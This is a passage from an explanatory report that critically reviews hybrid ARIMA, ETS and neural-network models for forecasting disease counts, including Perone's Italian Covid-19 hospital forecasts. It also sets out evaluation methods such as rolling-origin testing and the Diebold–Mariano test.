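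Errors of that size are plausible. The number of ordinary-ward patients rose from 401 on 29 February to 2,651 on 7 March, an average of about 31% a day (Buzzetti, 2021, *Report periodico su dati Protezione Civile*). At that rate, a naive forecast would have been 24% too low each day. ARIMA can follow a trend, so it should have done better, but the week before was harder to model because the counts were smaller and more erratic and the series had only just begun.

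The ETS results for mild patients are stronger evidence that the missing week matters. ETS had a MAPE of 4.32% and NNAR had 1.98%, a mean of 3.15%. Their hybrid's MAPE was 2.12%, a third below that mean, but its MAE was only 8% below the mean of its components. Two-model hybrids without NNAR had MAPEs only 2–3% below the means of their components. Cancelling errors would not normally reduce MAPE so much more than MAE. A few enormous percentage errors in the first week would, if they were included in ETS's average but not in the hybrid's.

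One of those errors seems to come from the ETS model's starting values. The model starts from a level of −182 patients and a slope of 118, so its fitted value for the first day is about −68. If there were 20 patients that day, the error would be about 440%, which alone would add almost 2 points to the MAPE. Perone describes a Box–Cox transformation before fitting ETS, but the negative starting level and the residual standard deviation of 222 patients indicate that this version of the model used the raw counts.

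In each series, the seven hybrids that contain NNAR had lower MAPE than their other components in all 12 comparisons. These wins are doubtful because the hybrids' errors leave out the first week, while the other components' errors include it. NNAR had lower MAPE than all seven hybrids, and that result stands because its errors leave out the same week. On MAE, the missing week probably puts NNAR at a slight disadvantage, because leaving out seven days with errors of only a few patients raises the average error by up to 3%.

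### The scale behind MASE

The published MASE values imply that the forecast errors were divided by about 1,840 patients for mild symptoms and 254 for intensive care. These divisors match the average error of a seven-day naive forecast better than that of the one-day naive forecast in the paper's formula.

Official weekly counts support this. From 29 February to 10 October, the number of ordinary-ward patients in Buzzetti's figures changed by an average of 1,892 from one Saturday to the next, and the number in intensive care changed by 256. The small differences from the published scales are expected because the figures include only one day in seven and miss the first days.

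The preprint used the same data, but its MASE values imply scales of 266 and 37 patients, roughly one seventh of those in the published version. ARIMA's MAE for mild patients barely changed, from 112 in the preprint to 116 in the published version, but its MASE fell from 0.42 to 0.063 because the benchmark was easier. The benchmark probably changed because Perone set a weekly frequency only in the published version.

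### Equal weights against cross-validated weights

Perone also combined the models with cross-validated weights, which are larger for models that forecast later data well. Equal weights gave smaller errors in 26 of 33 comparisons for mild patients and 31 of 33 for intensive care, so the main results use equal weights. These were again fitted errors, which put cross-validated weights at a disadvantage because they are not designed to improve the fit. The result is therefore weak evidence for the common finding that equal weights are hard to improve on.

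The weights themselves, which appear only in Perone's preprint, show how large that disadvantage could be. In the two-model hybrids with NNAR, the network received these weights:

| Hybrid | NNAR's weight, mild symptoms | NNAR's weight, intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA–NNAR | 0.302 | 0.389 |
| ETS–NNAR | 0.270 | 0.379 |

The weights are inversely proportional to the cross-validated errors, so NNAR's error for mild patients was about 2.3 times ARIMA's and 2.7 times ETS's. For intensive care patients, it was about 1.6 times that of either model. The hybrid of ARIMA and ETS gave slightly more weight to ETS in both series. ETS therefore did best on data the models were not fitted to, followed by ARIMA, and NNAR was clearly the worst. The published MAEs on the fitted data rank the three models in the opposite order, with NNAR best and ETS worst.

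Equal weights fit better than cross-validated weights mainly because they give more weight to NNAR, the component with the smallest fitted errors. For mild patients, equal weights reduced the MAE of hybrids with NNAR by about 3–6% and changed the MAE of the other hybrids by 0.2% or less. The study's preference for equal weights therefore provides no evidence about which weights forecast better.

The cross-validated errors have limits too. With the package's default settings, they would exclude the rise of the first wave. They would also be errors of one-day forecasts, since the preprint does not seem to have declared a weekly cycle. Even so, these weights are the only evidence in either version of how well the components forecast from many different dates.

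#### The network inside the hybrids

The preprint's separate NNAR model for mild patients had four inputs and two hidden nodes, but the networks inside its hybrids had seven inputs and four hidden nodes, so the separate model was not itself a component of the hybrids. Perone gives the residual variances of the larger networks, and their square roots are comparable with the hybrids' RMSEs.

| Hybrid in the preprint | Mild: network inside | Mild: hybrid | Intensive care: network inside | Intensive care: hybrid |
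|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA–NNAR | 185.1 | 190.5 | 19.0 | 19.6 |
| ETS–NNAR | 177.9 | 204.9 | 18.6 | 20.4 |
| ARIMA–ETS–NNAR | 177.1 | 201.0 | 18.3 | 20.4 |

In all six cases, the network inside the hybrid had a lower RMSE than the hybrid. The preprint still reports that most of these hybrids beat NNAR on RMSE, because it compares them with the smaller network, whose RMSE was 210.5 for mild patients and 21.0 for intensive care. The published paper gives NNAR the same number of inputs and nodes throughout but does not list the variances of the networks inside its hybrids. Some of its hybrids may have beaten NNAR for the same reason.

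### The published forecasts and the official counts

Perone's tables contain only fitted errors, but Perone also published daily forecasts for the 30 days from 14 October to 12 November, which provide a fairer test. Blitz Quotidiano's news reports of the ministry's daily bulletins give official counts for three of those dates (*Coronavirus bollettino 23 ottobre*, *Coronavirus bollettino 2 novembre* and *Coronavirus bollettino 12 novembre*). Slides from the government's Covid-19 commissioner (Commissario emergenza COVID, *Il coronavirus in Italia*, 2020) confirm the last intensive care figure. The table gives the six published forecasts for intensive care, with their percentage errors.

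| Intensive care | 23 October | 2 November | 12 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official count | 1,049 | 2,022 | 3,170 |
| NNAR | 972 (−7%) | 1,493 (−26%) | 1,985 (−37%) |
| ARIMA–NNAR | 1,175 (+12%) | 2,164 (+7%) | 3,270 (+3%) |
| ETS–NNAR | 1,092 (+4%) | 1,843 (−9%) | 2,604 (−18%) |
| NNAR–TBATS | 1,086 (+4%) | 1,909 (−6%) | 3,045 (−4%) |
| ARIMA–ETS–NNAR | 1,114 (+6%) | 1,915 (−5%) | 2,726 (−14%) |
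| ARIMA–NNAR–TBATS | 1,147 (+9%) | 2,110 (+4%) | 3,147 (−1%) |

All five hybrids were much closer than NNAR to the actual counts at 20 and 30 days. ARIMA–NNAR missed the count on 12 November by 100 patients, while NNAR was too low by 1,185. NNAR had the best fit of the single models, but a health service that relied on it would have been badly short of intensive care beds.

At shorter horizons, ARIMA–NNAR had no such advantage. There were 539 patients in intensive care on 14 October and 586 on 15 October, according to Blitz Quotidiano's *Coronavirus, bollettino del 15 ottobre*. ARIMA–NNAR had forecast 561 and 610, and NNAR was closer on both days with 552 and 587. NNAR was also closer than ARIMA–NNAR on 22 October, when Commissario emergenza COVID's *Report settimanale* (2020) gives a count of 992, and on 23 October, although three of the other hybrids beat NNAR on the 23rd. For a hospital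 planning ten days ahead, the choice among these models would have changed the national forecast by about 100 beds, in either direction.

For patients with mild symptoms, the published hybrids were all too low.

| Mild symptoms | 23 October | 2 November | 12 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official count | 10,549 | 19,840 | 29,873 |
| NNAR–TBATS | 9,624 (−9%) | 18,000 (−9%) | 25,039 (−16%) |
| ARIMA–NNAR | 9,397 (−11%) | 16,986 (−14%) | 21,669 (−27%) |
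| ARIMA–NNAR–TBATS | 9,259 (−12%) | 16,062 (−19%) | 21,430 (−28%) |
| ETS–NNAR | 8,699 (−18%) | 14,919 (−25%) | 19,385 (−35%) |
| ETS–NNAR–TBATS | 8,532 (−19%) | 14,200 (−28%) | 19,725 (−34%) |
| ARIMA–ETS–NNAR | 8,713 (−17%) | 14,124 (−29%) | 17,681 (−41%) |

The figures for ARIMA–NNAR–TBATS come from the paper's text, because its column in the appendix repeats the forecasts of ETS–NNAR–TBATS. For this series, NNAR–TBATS had both the best fit of the hybrids, by MAE and RMSE, and the best forecast, but that forecast was still more than 4,800 beds too low after 30 days.

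Perone concludes that the models with the best fit were also closer to the later data, but intensive care is a counterexample. NNAR had the second-lowest fitted MAE of all 15 models there, yet Perone lists it with ETS and ETS–TBATS as the three models whose trends differed from the observed one. TBATS had the highest fitted MAE and is not on that list.

#### Whether the hybrids beat their best component

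The published forecasts are not enough to answer this question, because the appendix gives daily forecasts for only the six best-fitting models in each series. The six for intensive care include one single model, NNAR, and the six for mild patients include none. ARIMA, ETS and TBATS forecasts appear only in graphs. According to Perone, ARIMA and TBATS matched the intensive care data well, so either could have been as close as the hybrids.

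It should be possible to work out ARIMA's forecast from the hybrid's. If an equal average of ARIMA and NNAR is 3,270 and NNAR is 1,985, ARIMA must be 4,555, far above the actual 3,170. The hybrid would then be a textbook case of two large errors cancelling. But the other forecasts do not fit this calculation. If the components are the same in every hybrid, the forecast of ARIMA–ETS–NNAR must be

$$\frac{2 \times 3{,}270 + 2 \times 2{,}604 - 1{,}985}{3} \approx 3{,}254$$

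where 2,604 is the forecast of ETS–NNAR. The published figure is 2,726, more than 500 patients lower. At least one component must therefore have differed between models. The network is the most likely one, since it starts from random weights each time it is trained, although different transformations of the data could also be responsible. In either case, the hybrids' success against NNAR does not show that adding ARIMA or TBATS to that particular network produced the improvement.

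#### What one forecast origin can show

All of these forecasts start from 13 October and follow a single course of the epidemic, so their daily errors are closely related. ARIMA–NNAR's intensive care forecast was too high on all three dates in the table, and every hybrid's forecast for mild patients was too low on all three.

The test period also covers only rising patient numbers. In Buzzetti's weekly figures, ordinary-ward patients peaked at 34,063 on 21 November and intensive care patients at 3,762 on 28 November, both after the last forecast. Some hybrids extended a rising trend better than NNAR did in autumn 2020, but none was tested at a peak.

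### What the preprint had forecast

The journal received the paper in February 2021, when all the outcomes were known. Perone submitted the preprint on 22 October 2020, so its forecasts for later dates were made before the outcomes. The preprint used the same data up to 13 October, but its weights were cross-validated and its models had no weekly cycle. The table compares the two versions' forecasts for 12 November.

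| | Preprint | Published paper | Official count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild: ARIMA–NNAR | 18,292 | 21,669 | 29,873 |
| Mild: ETS–NNAR | 14,859 | 19,385 | 29,873 |
| Mild: ARIMA–ETS–NNAR | 14,481 | 17,681 | 29,873 |
| Intensive care: ARIMA–NNAR | 2,702 | 3,270 | 3,170 |
| Intensive care: ETS–NNAR | 1,606 | 2,604 | 3,170 |
| Intensive care: ARIMA–ETS–NNAR | 2,401 | 2,726 | 3,170 |

All six forecasts were higher in the published paper than in the preprint, and closer to the outcomes. Some of the changes had good reasons, since hospital data often have a weekly pattern and Perone cites advice from Hyndman for setting the frequency to 7. Nothing suggests that Perone chose the new settings to match the outcomes, but a forecast revised after the event is not a blind test. The revision raised ARIMA–NNAR's intensive care forecast by 568 patients, more than five times its final error of 100, so that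 small error depended on settings that differed from those in the preprint.

The preprint's forecasts for intensive care were good at first. Those from ARIMA–NNAR were 12% too high on 23 October, 2% too high on 2 November and 15% too low on 12 November. For patients with mild symptoms, the same model's forecasts were 16%, 29% and 39% too low on those dates. By 12 November, the forecasts from ETS–NNAR, which the preprint ranked among the three best models, were about half the actual numbers in both series.

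Perone also predicted that beds would need to double in ten days and triple in about 20. The number of intensive care patients almost doubled between 14 and 23 October, but by 2 November it was 3.75 times as high as on 14 October. In the preprint, Perone expected the peak in mid-December at the earliest. It came about three weeks sooner, and for ordinary wards it was far higher than the hybrid models had forecast. On 21 November, there were 34,063 patients on ordinary wards, while the ARIMA–NNAR forecast was 20,085. By 12 December, the number on those wards had fallen to 28,066.

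## Disease studies that hold back one test period

Perone ranked the Italian models by how closely they fitted past data. In many other disease studies, researchers use a fairer design. They take several years of counts, usually monthly, fit each model to all but the final months, forecast those months once and compare the errors. But the result rests on forecasts from a single starting point, and often on only 8 to 20 errors.

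Some studies hold back no test period. In *Seasonality and Trend Forecasting of Tuberculosis Prevalence Data in Eastern Cape*, Azeez, Obaromi and colleagues (2016) concluded that a residual hybrid of seasonal ARIMA (SARIMA) and NNAR predicted tuberculosis in the South African province better than SARIMA alone. They based this on the AIC and on errors over the data used to fit the models. *Application of ARIMA, and hybrid ARIMA Models*, a study of tuberculosis in Kenyan children, nevertheless cites this result as evidence that hybrids forecast more accurately.

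### Studies in which a hybrid did best

Brucellosis is a bacterial infection that people catch mainly from livestock and contaminated animal products. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Temporal trends analysis of human brucellosis incidence in mainland China*, used a wavelet transform to split monthly case counts into a smooth part and the remaining rapid fluctuations. They forecast the smooth part with ARIMA and the fluctuations with ETS, then added the two forecasts. This makes the model neither an averaging hybrid nor a residual one. The table compares its MAE, in cases, with those of ARIMA and ETS models of the unsplit series.

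| Test period | ARIMA | ETS | Hybrid | Hybrid's reduction from ETS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 to February 2018 (8 months) | 598 | 361 | 237 | 34% |
| January 2017 to February 2018 (14 months) | 1,430 | 707 | 464 | 34% |
| July 2016 to February 2018 (20 months) | 1,489 | 985 | 424 | 57% |

The hybrid also beat both single models on RMSE and MAPE in every period. The gains over the better single model are large, but the three periods are not separate tests, because they all end in February 2018 and share the last eight months. Wang and colleagues do not say whether they split the series before or after removing the test months. Splitting it first would have let the test data influence the last few training values.

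*Comparison of Traditional and Hybrid Time Series Models for Forecasting COVID-19 Cases* (Prajapati, Swaraj and colleagues, 2021) tested a residual hybrid of ARIMA and NARNN, a network similar to NNAR. It reports an RMSE about 35% below ARIMA's, but this comes from a single ten-day test on cumulative US cases in May 2020 (3,675 against 5,677). The reduction was 22% for cumulative cases in Brazil and between 13% and 21% in three Indian test periods. The hybrid beat ARIMA in every test, including those on India's daily cases, deaths and recoveries. However, all the test periods come from the growth phase of the first wave. The researchers also did not train a NARNN on the original series, so it is unclear whether the hybrid would have beaten the network alone.

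Cumulative totals make every model look accurate, because most of the total is already known when the forecast is made. Over the same ten days in India, ARIMA had a MAPE of 0.7% for cumulative cases and 7.8% for daily cases. The published results also list an exponential smoothing model with an MAE of 279 and an RMSE of 3,557, which is impossible. With an MAE of 279 over ten days, the RMSE could be at most 883, even if the whole error fell on one day.

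Wu, Guo and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of Two Hybrid Models for Forecasting the Incidence of Hemorrhagic Fever*, studied a rodent-borne viral disease in Jiangsu province, China. They fitted models to monthly rates from 2004 to 2011 and forecast the 12 months of 2012. One model was a residual hybrid of ARIMA and NARNN. The other hybrid fed ARIMA's forecast and the date into a generalized regression neural network (GRNN), whose forecast is a weighted average of past outcomes for similar inputs. The GRNN's output replaces ARIMA's forecast instead of correcting it.

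| | MSE (× 10⁻⁴) | MAE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 1.49 | 0.0090 | 48.6% |
| ARIMA–GRNN | 0.97 | 0.0078 | 49.0% |
| ARIMA–NARNN | 0.94 | 0.0074 | 35.7% |

ARIMA–NARNN had the lowest error on all three measures, while ARIMA–GRNN beat ARIMA on two but had a slightly higher MAPE. The ranking of the two hybrids depends on August 2012, when the rate was 0.0025, or about two cases in a province of some 79 million people if the rates are per 100,000. ARIMA–GRNN forecast about eight cases, and that error accounts for half of its MAPE for the year. Without August, ARIMA–GRNN would have the lowest error on all three measures, with a MAPE of 27%, against 37% for ARIMA–NARNN and 43% for ARIMA.

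### Studies in which a single model did best

Akermi, L'Hadj and Selmane (2021), in *Epidemiology and Time Series Analysis of Human Brucellosis in Tebessa Province, Algeria*, fitted SARIMA, NNAR and a residual hybrid of the two to monthly brucellosis cases from 2000 to 2015. They tested the models on the 48 months from 2016 to 2019, the longest test period among these studies.

| | Fitted MAE | Test MAE | Test RMSE | Test MAPE |
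|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARIMA | 0.361 | 0.247 | 0.286 | 6.0% |
| NNAR | 0.089 | 0.637 | 0.808 | 19.7% |
| SARIMA–NNAR | 0.250 | 0.272 | 0.314 | 6.6% |

NNAR fit the training data far better than the other models, but its forecasts were by far the worst. The correlation between its values and the actual ones fell from 0.99 in the training data to 0.54 in the test period.

The hybrid forecast the test period much better than NNAR but not as well as SARIMA alone, which had the lowest error on all three measures. In the abstract, Akermi and colleagues instead emphasise that the hybrid was slightly more accurate for 2020, a year outside the main test. The comparison also does not isolate what the network added, because the SARIMA model inside the hybrid has a different order from the one tested alone.

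These errors are too small to be numbers of cases, which ranged from 2 to 260 a month. They are probably in the logarithm of cases, which is what the SARIMA model forecast. An average log error of 0.247 means a typical forecast was too high or too low by a factor of about 1.28. The MAPE of 6% is then a percentage of the logarithm, and makes the forecasts look much more precise than they were.

Tang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological characteristics and incidence prediction of varicella from 2014 to 2023*, used a more careful split for chickenpox in Chongqing, China. They used a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which processes a series in order and keeps a memory of earlier values. They chose the network's size using data from 2022, retrained it, and held back the 12 months of 2023 for the test. The LSTM alone had the lowest RMSE, at 1.52 cases per 100,000 people, compared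 with 1.91 for SARIMA and 1.99 for a residual hybrid of the two. The LSTM also had the lowest MAE, at 1.19, while the hybrid was slightly better than SARIMA, at 1.47 against 1.49.

For hepatitis E in China, a neural network beat a seasonal naive forecast by only 0.14 percentage points on MAPE and did worse on RMSE. Qin, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Collateral effects of COVID-19 countermeasures on hepatitis E incidence pattern*, fitted three single models and no hybrid to monthly cases from 2013 to 2018, then forecast 2019. NNAR had the lowest MAPE, 5.32%, compared with 5.44% for Holt–Winters, a seasonal form of exponential smoothing, and 5.46% for SARIMA. It also had the highest RMSE. The SARIMA model that the software selected contains only a seasonal difference, so it is a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from 12 months earlier.

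### ARIMA–LSTM hybrids from 2025

Newer hybrids often replace the small autoregressive network with an LSTM. Mahmud (2025), in *Hybrid ARIMA-LSTM for COVID-19 forecasting*, tested one such residual hybrid on daily Malaysian data from January to September 2021, holding back the last 39 days as the test period.

| RMSE | ARIMA | LSTM | ARIMA–LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,602.8 | 1,831.0 | 1,581.6 |
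| Recoveries | 1,993.6 | 2,877.6 | 1,993.3 |
| Deaths | 60.1 | 155.9 | 59.4 |

The hybrid had the lowest RMSE for all three series, but it beat ARIMA by only 1.3% for cases and 0.01% for recoveries. For deaths, its MAE and MAPE were worse than ARIMA's. Mahmud nevertheless recommends hybrids to health organisations and, in the discussion, describes the LSTM as far more accurate than ARIMA, although the results table shows the opposite.

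Du, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Application and comparison of ARIMA, LSTM, and ARIMA-LSTM models*, report the largest improvement from a hybrid model. They fitted models to monthly cases of foodborne disease in Liaoning province, China, from 2015 to 2023 and forecast 2024. The RMSE was 300 for ARIMA, 409 for the LSTM and 0.44 for the hybrid, in months with between 182 and 3,484 cases.

The hybrid's forecasts are too accurate to be genuine. It forecast 276.56 when the actual count was 277, 181.56 when it was 182, and 420.56 when it was 421. In 11 of the 12 months, the forecast was about 0.44 below the actual count, and the exception, August, looks like a misprint. The most likely explanation is that the network received ARIMA's actual residuals for 2024, since adding those to ARIMA's forecasts reproduces the actual counts.

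The forecasts for 2025 support this explanation. No actual residuals existed for that year, so the network had no outcomes to copy, and it seems to have added almost nothing. The hybrid's 2025 forecasts are almost identical to the ones ARIMA alone made for 2024. For July, the hybrid forecast 2,410.36 cases in 2025, and ARIMA forecast 2,410.42 in 2024.

### How much luck a short test allows

In a test of 12 months, one or two of them can decide the ranking. The LSTM's win in Chongqing came entirely from November and December 2023, when chickenpox peaked and both other models forecast far too low. The monthly forecasts that Tang and colleagues published make it possible to score the first ten months separately:

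| RMSE | SARIMA | LSTM | SARIMA–LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to October | 1.25 | 1.53 | 1.16 |
| Full year | 1.91 | 1.52 | 1.99 |

If the data had ended in October, the hybrid would have been the best model and the LSTM the worst. The peak is arguably the most important part of the test for a health service, but the test includes only one peak.

The ranking of models can also change in a later test period. Qin and colleagues refitted their three models to data up to 2019 and compared the forecasts with data from five stages of the following years. Holt–Winters was the most accurate in four of them. From March 2021 to November 2022, when the disease had mostly returned to its earlier pattern, Holt–Winters had a MAPE of 7.0%, compared with 9.4% for NNAR, which had the lowest MAPE for 2019.

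#### Choosing a hybrid after seeing the test data

Luck matters more when researchers try several models and recommend the one with the lowest test error. Suppose ARIMA and ten hybrids are equally good, with the same true MAE. By symmetry, each is equally likely to score best, so the chance that at least one hybrid beats ARIMA is 10/11, or 91%, however long the test is.

The size of the apparent win depends on the length of the test. If errors in different months are independent and normally distributed, and any two models' errors in the same month have a correlation of 0.9, a model's measured MAE over 12 months varies around 100 with a standard deviation of about 22. Most of this variation is common to all the models, because their errors tend to be large in the same months. The rest is specific to each model and has a standard deviation of about 10. The lowest of ten draws from a normal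 distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the best of the ten hybrids should have an MAE of about 84.

| Equally good hybrids tried | Chance that at least one beats ARIMA | Average MAE of the best hybrid, 8 months | Average MAE of the best hybrid, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 75% | 89 | 91 |
| 5 | 83% | 85 | 88 |
| 10 | 91% | 81 | 84 |

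A researcher who tries ten hybrids on a year of monthly data should therefore expect to find one that looks 16% better than ARIMA, even if none of them is better. If the correlation between the models' errors were 0.5, the best hybrid would look about 30% better. The apparent gain would also be larger if errors persisted from month to month, as they usually do. Choosing the best of several hybrids in this way could explain improvements as large as those for Covid-19 in India. It is less able to explain the 34–57% gains for brucellosis in China, unless the models' errors were only weakly correlated.

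Some studies choose the best model by its errors on a single test period. *Comparative Performance of Mechanistic, Statistical, and Hybrid Models of Forecasting Dengue Fever* compares 12 hybrids for Somalia, including one of ARIMA, ETS and NNAR, on one test set. ARIMA–TBATS had the lowest errors, and the study declares it superior. Its MAPE was 6.49%, compared with 7.03% for ARIMA–ETS and 7.73% for ARIMA–NNAR. For each of these three hybrids, the mean error equals the mean absolute error, so all of its forecasts must have missed in the same direction. Their ranking therefore mainly reflects which one had the smallest bias in that period. The study's explanation, based on demographic trends and environmental spikes, goes well beyond this evidence.

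The best hybrid can also change from place to place. *Hybrid neural network models for time series disease prediction* (Furkan, Ayman and Uddin, 2024) compared four hybrid networks on influenza in eight countries. SARIMA–LSTM was the best on average, but it had the lowest RMSE in only three countries.

Choosing a model by its test errors can also favor the single model. In the first Malaysian study, Mahmud considered ARIMA orders from 0 to 9 for each of p, d and q, which allows 1,000 combinations, and kept the one with the lowest errors. Its reported errors match the final test errors, so Mahmud apparently used the test data to choose the order. The model selected for cases differences the series four times, twice the maximum that R's automatic function allows.

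PeerJ's *Review History* (2025) for this study shows that referees recognised some of these dangers. One reviewer objected that the first version's seven-day test period was too short. The editor later warned that a single split risked fitting the results to "one arbitrary partition" and asked whether the differences were statistically significant. The published version still uses a single split, but it has a longer test period and a statistical test, which found no significant difference between the hybrid and ARIMA for cases or recoveries.

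Making every choice on a separate validation period, as the Chongqing study did for its networks, guards against tuning models to the test data. Tang and colleagues tried LSTMs of different sizes, whose RMSEs ranged from 1.57 to 3.39, a much wider gap than that between their final models. Choosing the size on the test year could therefore have produced almost any ranking of the models.

### Weak baselines

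A hybrid can also come out ahead because the model it is compared with is poor. Of the studies described here, only the Liaoning one deliberately includes a naive forecast. Repeating the 2023 counts gave an RMSE of 204 for 2024, compared with 300 for ARIMA and 409 for the LSTM. In studies without this check, a hybrid's error could be a third lower than ARIMA's and the hybrid could still be no more accurate than repeating last year's figures.

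ARIMA was a weak baseline for brucellosis in China. Annual cases fell from 56,989 in 2015 to 38,554 in 2017, so monthly counts averaged 1,536 lower in 2017 than in 2015. A forecast for 2017 that repeated the 2015 monthly counts would therefore have had an MAE of at least 1,536. ARIMA had data up to the end of 2016, yet its MAE was 1,430 in the 14-month test, which covers 2017 and two more months. ETS was a much stronger baseline, so the hybrid's gain over ETS is more informative than its gain over ARIMA.

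In Jiangsu, the ARIMA model forecast a negative rate of disease for two months, which a logarithmic transformation would have prevented. Its forecasts were too low in nine of the 12 months. The ARIMA–GRNN forecasts were higher than ARIMA's in every month, by 0.007 to 0.011. Adding the average difference, 0.0094, to each ARIMA forecast would have produced an MAE of 0.0080, almost the same as the hybrid's 0.0078. The network therefore added a nearly constant amount in the test year, rather than the nonlinear pattern that Wu and colleagues introduced it to capture.

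The Malaysian data show how much the baseline's strength depends on the researcher. Mahmud, Musa and colleagues (2026) reused the same case series and test period in *Enhancing COVID‐19 Forecasting Accuracy in Malaysia Using a Hybrid ARIMA‐LSTM Model*, but with a different ARIMA order.

| RMSE for cases | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 1,603 | 1,858 |
| LSTM | 1,831 | 1,802 |
| ARIMA–LSTM | 1,582 | 1,856 |

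Changing the ARIMA order shifted the RMSE by 255 cases, while adding the LSTM reduced it by only 21 in the first study and 2 in the second. The 2025 ARIMA model would have easily beaten the 2026 hybrid. The 2026 study is also inconsistent about the LSTM's RMSE, which it gives as 1,802 but which averages 1,235 in a table of repeated training runs.

Mahmud and colleagues' main claim is about another version of the hybrid, which adds temperature, rainfall, vaccination and population density and has an RMSE of 949. Its equations use each day's actual weather, which a forecaster would not know in advance. Population density was constant, so it cannot have helped. The models also do not seem to have been tested on the same days. R² is one minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the outcomes, so the published figures imply a variance of 3.62 million for ARIMA and the plain hybrid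 but 4.25 million for the version with the added variables. If the test days were identical, all three variances would be the same.

### Which results get published

Researchers who find that their hybrid is no better than ARIMA may never write a paper about it, or may emphasise whichever comparison the hybrid won. How often this happens in disease forecasting is unknown. No systematic review appears to have counted how often hybrids beat their best component on held-out disease data. The closest review is probably *Hybrid Forecasting Methods* (2023), which covers hybrid methods in general.

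In the introduction to the Jiangsu study, Wu and colleagues cite five earlier papers on hybrids of ARIMA and neural networks, for schistosomiasis, hand-foot-mouth disease, dysentery and tuberculosis, and report that every hybrid was more accurate than ARIMA alone. If hybrids and ARIMA were equally good and each team had tested one hybrid chosen in advance, the probability of five wins out of five would be 1 in 32. If each team had tried ten hybrids and reported the best, the probability would be (10/11)⁵, or 62%. An unbroken run of published wins is therefore weak evidence for hybrids unless the researchers also disclose how many models they tried.

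## Comparisons across several series, horizons and forecast dates

A hybrid can beat single models in one test year by luck, especially if the year contains only one peak. Researchers can reduce this risk by forecasting several series, from several dates and at several horizons. In studies that do some of this, hybrids beat single models in many comparisons, but often by small margins, and no hybrid does so in all of them.

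### Rolling-origin evaluation

A rolling-origin evaluation simulates issuing a new forecast every week. The researcher picks several past dates as forecast origins and, for each one, hides all later data. The table shows a schedule with four weekly origins and two horizons.

| Forecast origin | 7-day forecast is for | 14-day forecast is for | Earlier 14-day forecasts that can set the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
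| 1 March | 8 March | 15 March | None |
| 8 March | 15 March | 22 March | None |
| 15 March | 22 March | 29 March | The one from 1 March |
| 22 March | 29 March | 5 April | Those from 1 and 8 March |

The researcher repeats the same steps at each origin:

1. Fit every component again on the data up to that date, including any automatic choice of ARIMA order or network size.
2. Set the hybrid's weights from earlier forecasts whose outcomes are already known.
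3. Forecast with each component, the hybrid and a naive forecast.
4. Record the errors separately for each horizon, then move to the next origin.

The second step is easy to get wrong. The 14-day forecast made on 1 March is for 15 March, so its error is still unknown on 8 March. The hybrid therefore has to use equal weights, or weights from older data, at the first two origins. If a researcher calculates one set of weights from all four origins and then scores the hybrid on the same four, the weights have been fitted to the test data.

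Averaging errors over all horizons can hide the result a planner needs. A hybrid's error might be 2 patients smaller than ARIMA's at one day ahead but 10 patients larger at two weeks. Comparing both models with a naive forecast at each horizon shows whether either was worth using there.

Adding forecast origins helps only if they cover different epidemic conditions. The four in the table probably all fall in the same phase of the same wave, so a model that suits that phase would forecast best at all four. A better schedule would include origins during growth, peak and decline in more than one wave.

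### The Diebold–Mariano test

Suppose a hybrid has a lower average error than ARIMA over 20 origins. The Diebold–Mariano test, named after two economists, estimates how easily chance could have produced the difference. For each forecast, the researcher subtracts one model's loss from the other's, $d_i = L(e_{1,i}) - L(e_{2,i})$, where the loss $L$ is usually the absolute or squared error. All $n$ forecasts must have the same horizon $h$, measured in steps between origins. The test statistic is

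$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_k\right)}}$$

where $\bar d$ is the average difference, $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differences and $\hat\gamma_k$ is the covariance between differences $k$ origins apart. In a large sample, a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

The errors of forecasts made on nearby dates covary because the forecasts overlap. A 14-day forecast made on 1 March and another made on 2 March share 13 of their 14 days, so an unexpected outbreak on 10 March would cause errors in both. If both were naive forecasts and daily changes in the count were independent, their errors would have a correlation of 13/14, or about 0.93. Four weeks of daily forecasts would then provide about as much information on the naive forecast's average error as two or three independent forecasts.

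In small samples the test finds significant differences too often. The usual correction, by Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold, multiplies the statistic by

$$\sqrt{\frac{n + 1 - 2h + h(h-1)/n}{n}}$$

and compares the result with a t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, which has a higher threshold.

For example, suppose a hybrid's absolute error is 5 patients lower on average over 20 weekly origins at a two-week horizon, and the differences have a standard deviation of 10. Ignoring the overlap between forecasts gives a statistic of 2.24, which looks significant. Accounting for a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring differences lowers it to 1.58. The small-sample correction reduces it further to 1.46, below the t threshold of 2.09.

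If the number of forecasts equals the number of steps in the horizon, as with 14 daily forecasts each made 14 days ahead, the correction factor is zero and no difference can be significant. A study with one forecast origin has only one error at each horizon, so the 15 daily errors from a single 15-day forecast do not count as 15 separate trials of a model.

### Residual hybrids on nine economic series

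Taskaya-Temizel and Casey ran an early, direct test of residual hybrids. They used nine monthly series, five from US retail and four on production, each with 120 to 660 values. They forecast the last 12 months of each series one month ahead, which is the easiest horizon for a residual hybrid.

For the linear component, they fitted an autoregression (ARIMA without the moving average terms) to the detrended data. For the nonlinear part, they tried 256 network designs with up to 32 inputs and 32 hidden nodes, and trained each from 30 random starts. They also trained the same range of networks on the series itself, a comparison missing from many studies of residual hybrids. The table gives the RMSE of the best design in each group, averaged over the 30 starts.

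| Series | Linear model | Network alone | Residual hybrid | Hybrid compared with the better single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 551.8 | 628.7 | 726.6 | 32% worse |
| Hardware | 25.75 | 35.70 | 25.39 | 1% better |
| Clothing | 350.5 | 372.5 | 381.8 | 9% worse |
| Furniture | 179.7 | 173.1 | 173.0 | Equal |
| Bookstores | 111.2 | 91.5 | 99.3 | 9% worse |
| Durable goods | 2.72 | 2.91 | 2.71 | Under 1% better |
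| Fuels | 1.53 | 1.64 | 1.52 | Under 1% better |
| Consumer goods | 0.97 | 1.07 | 0.98 | 1% worse |
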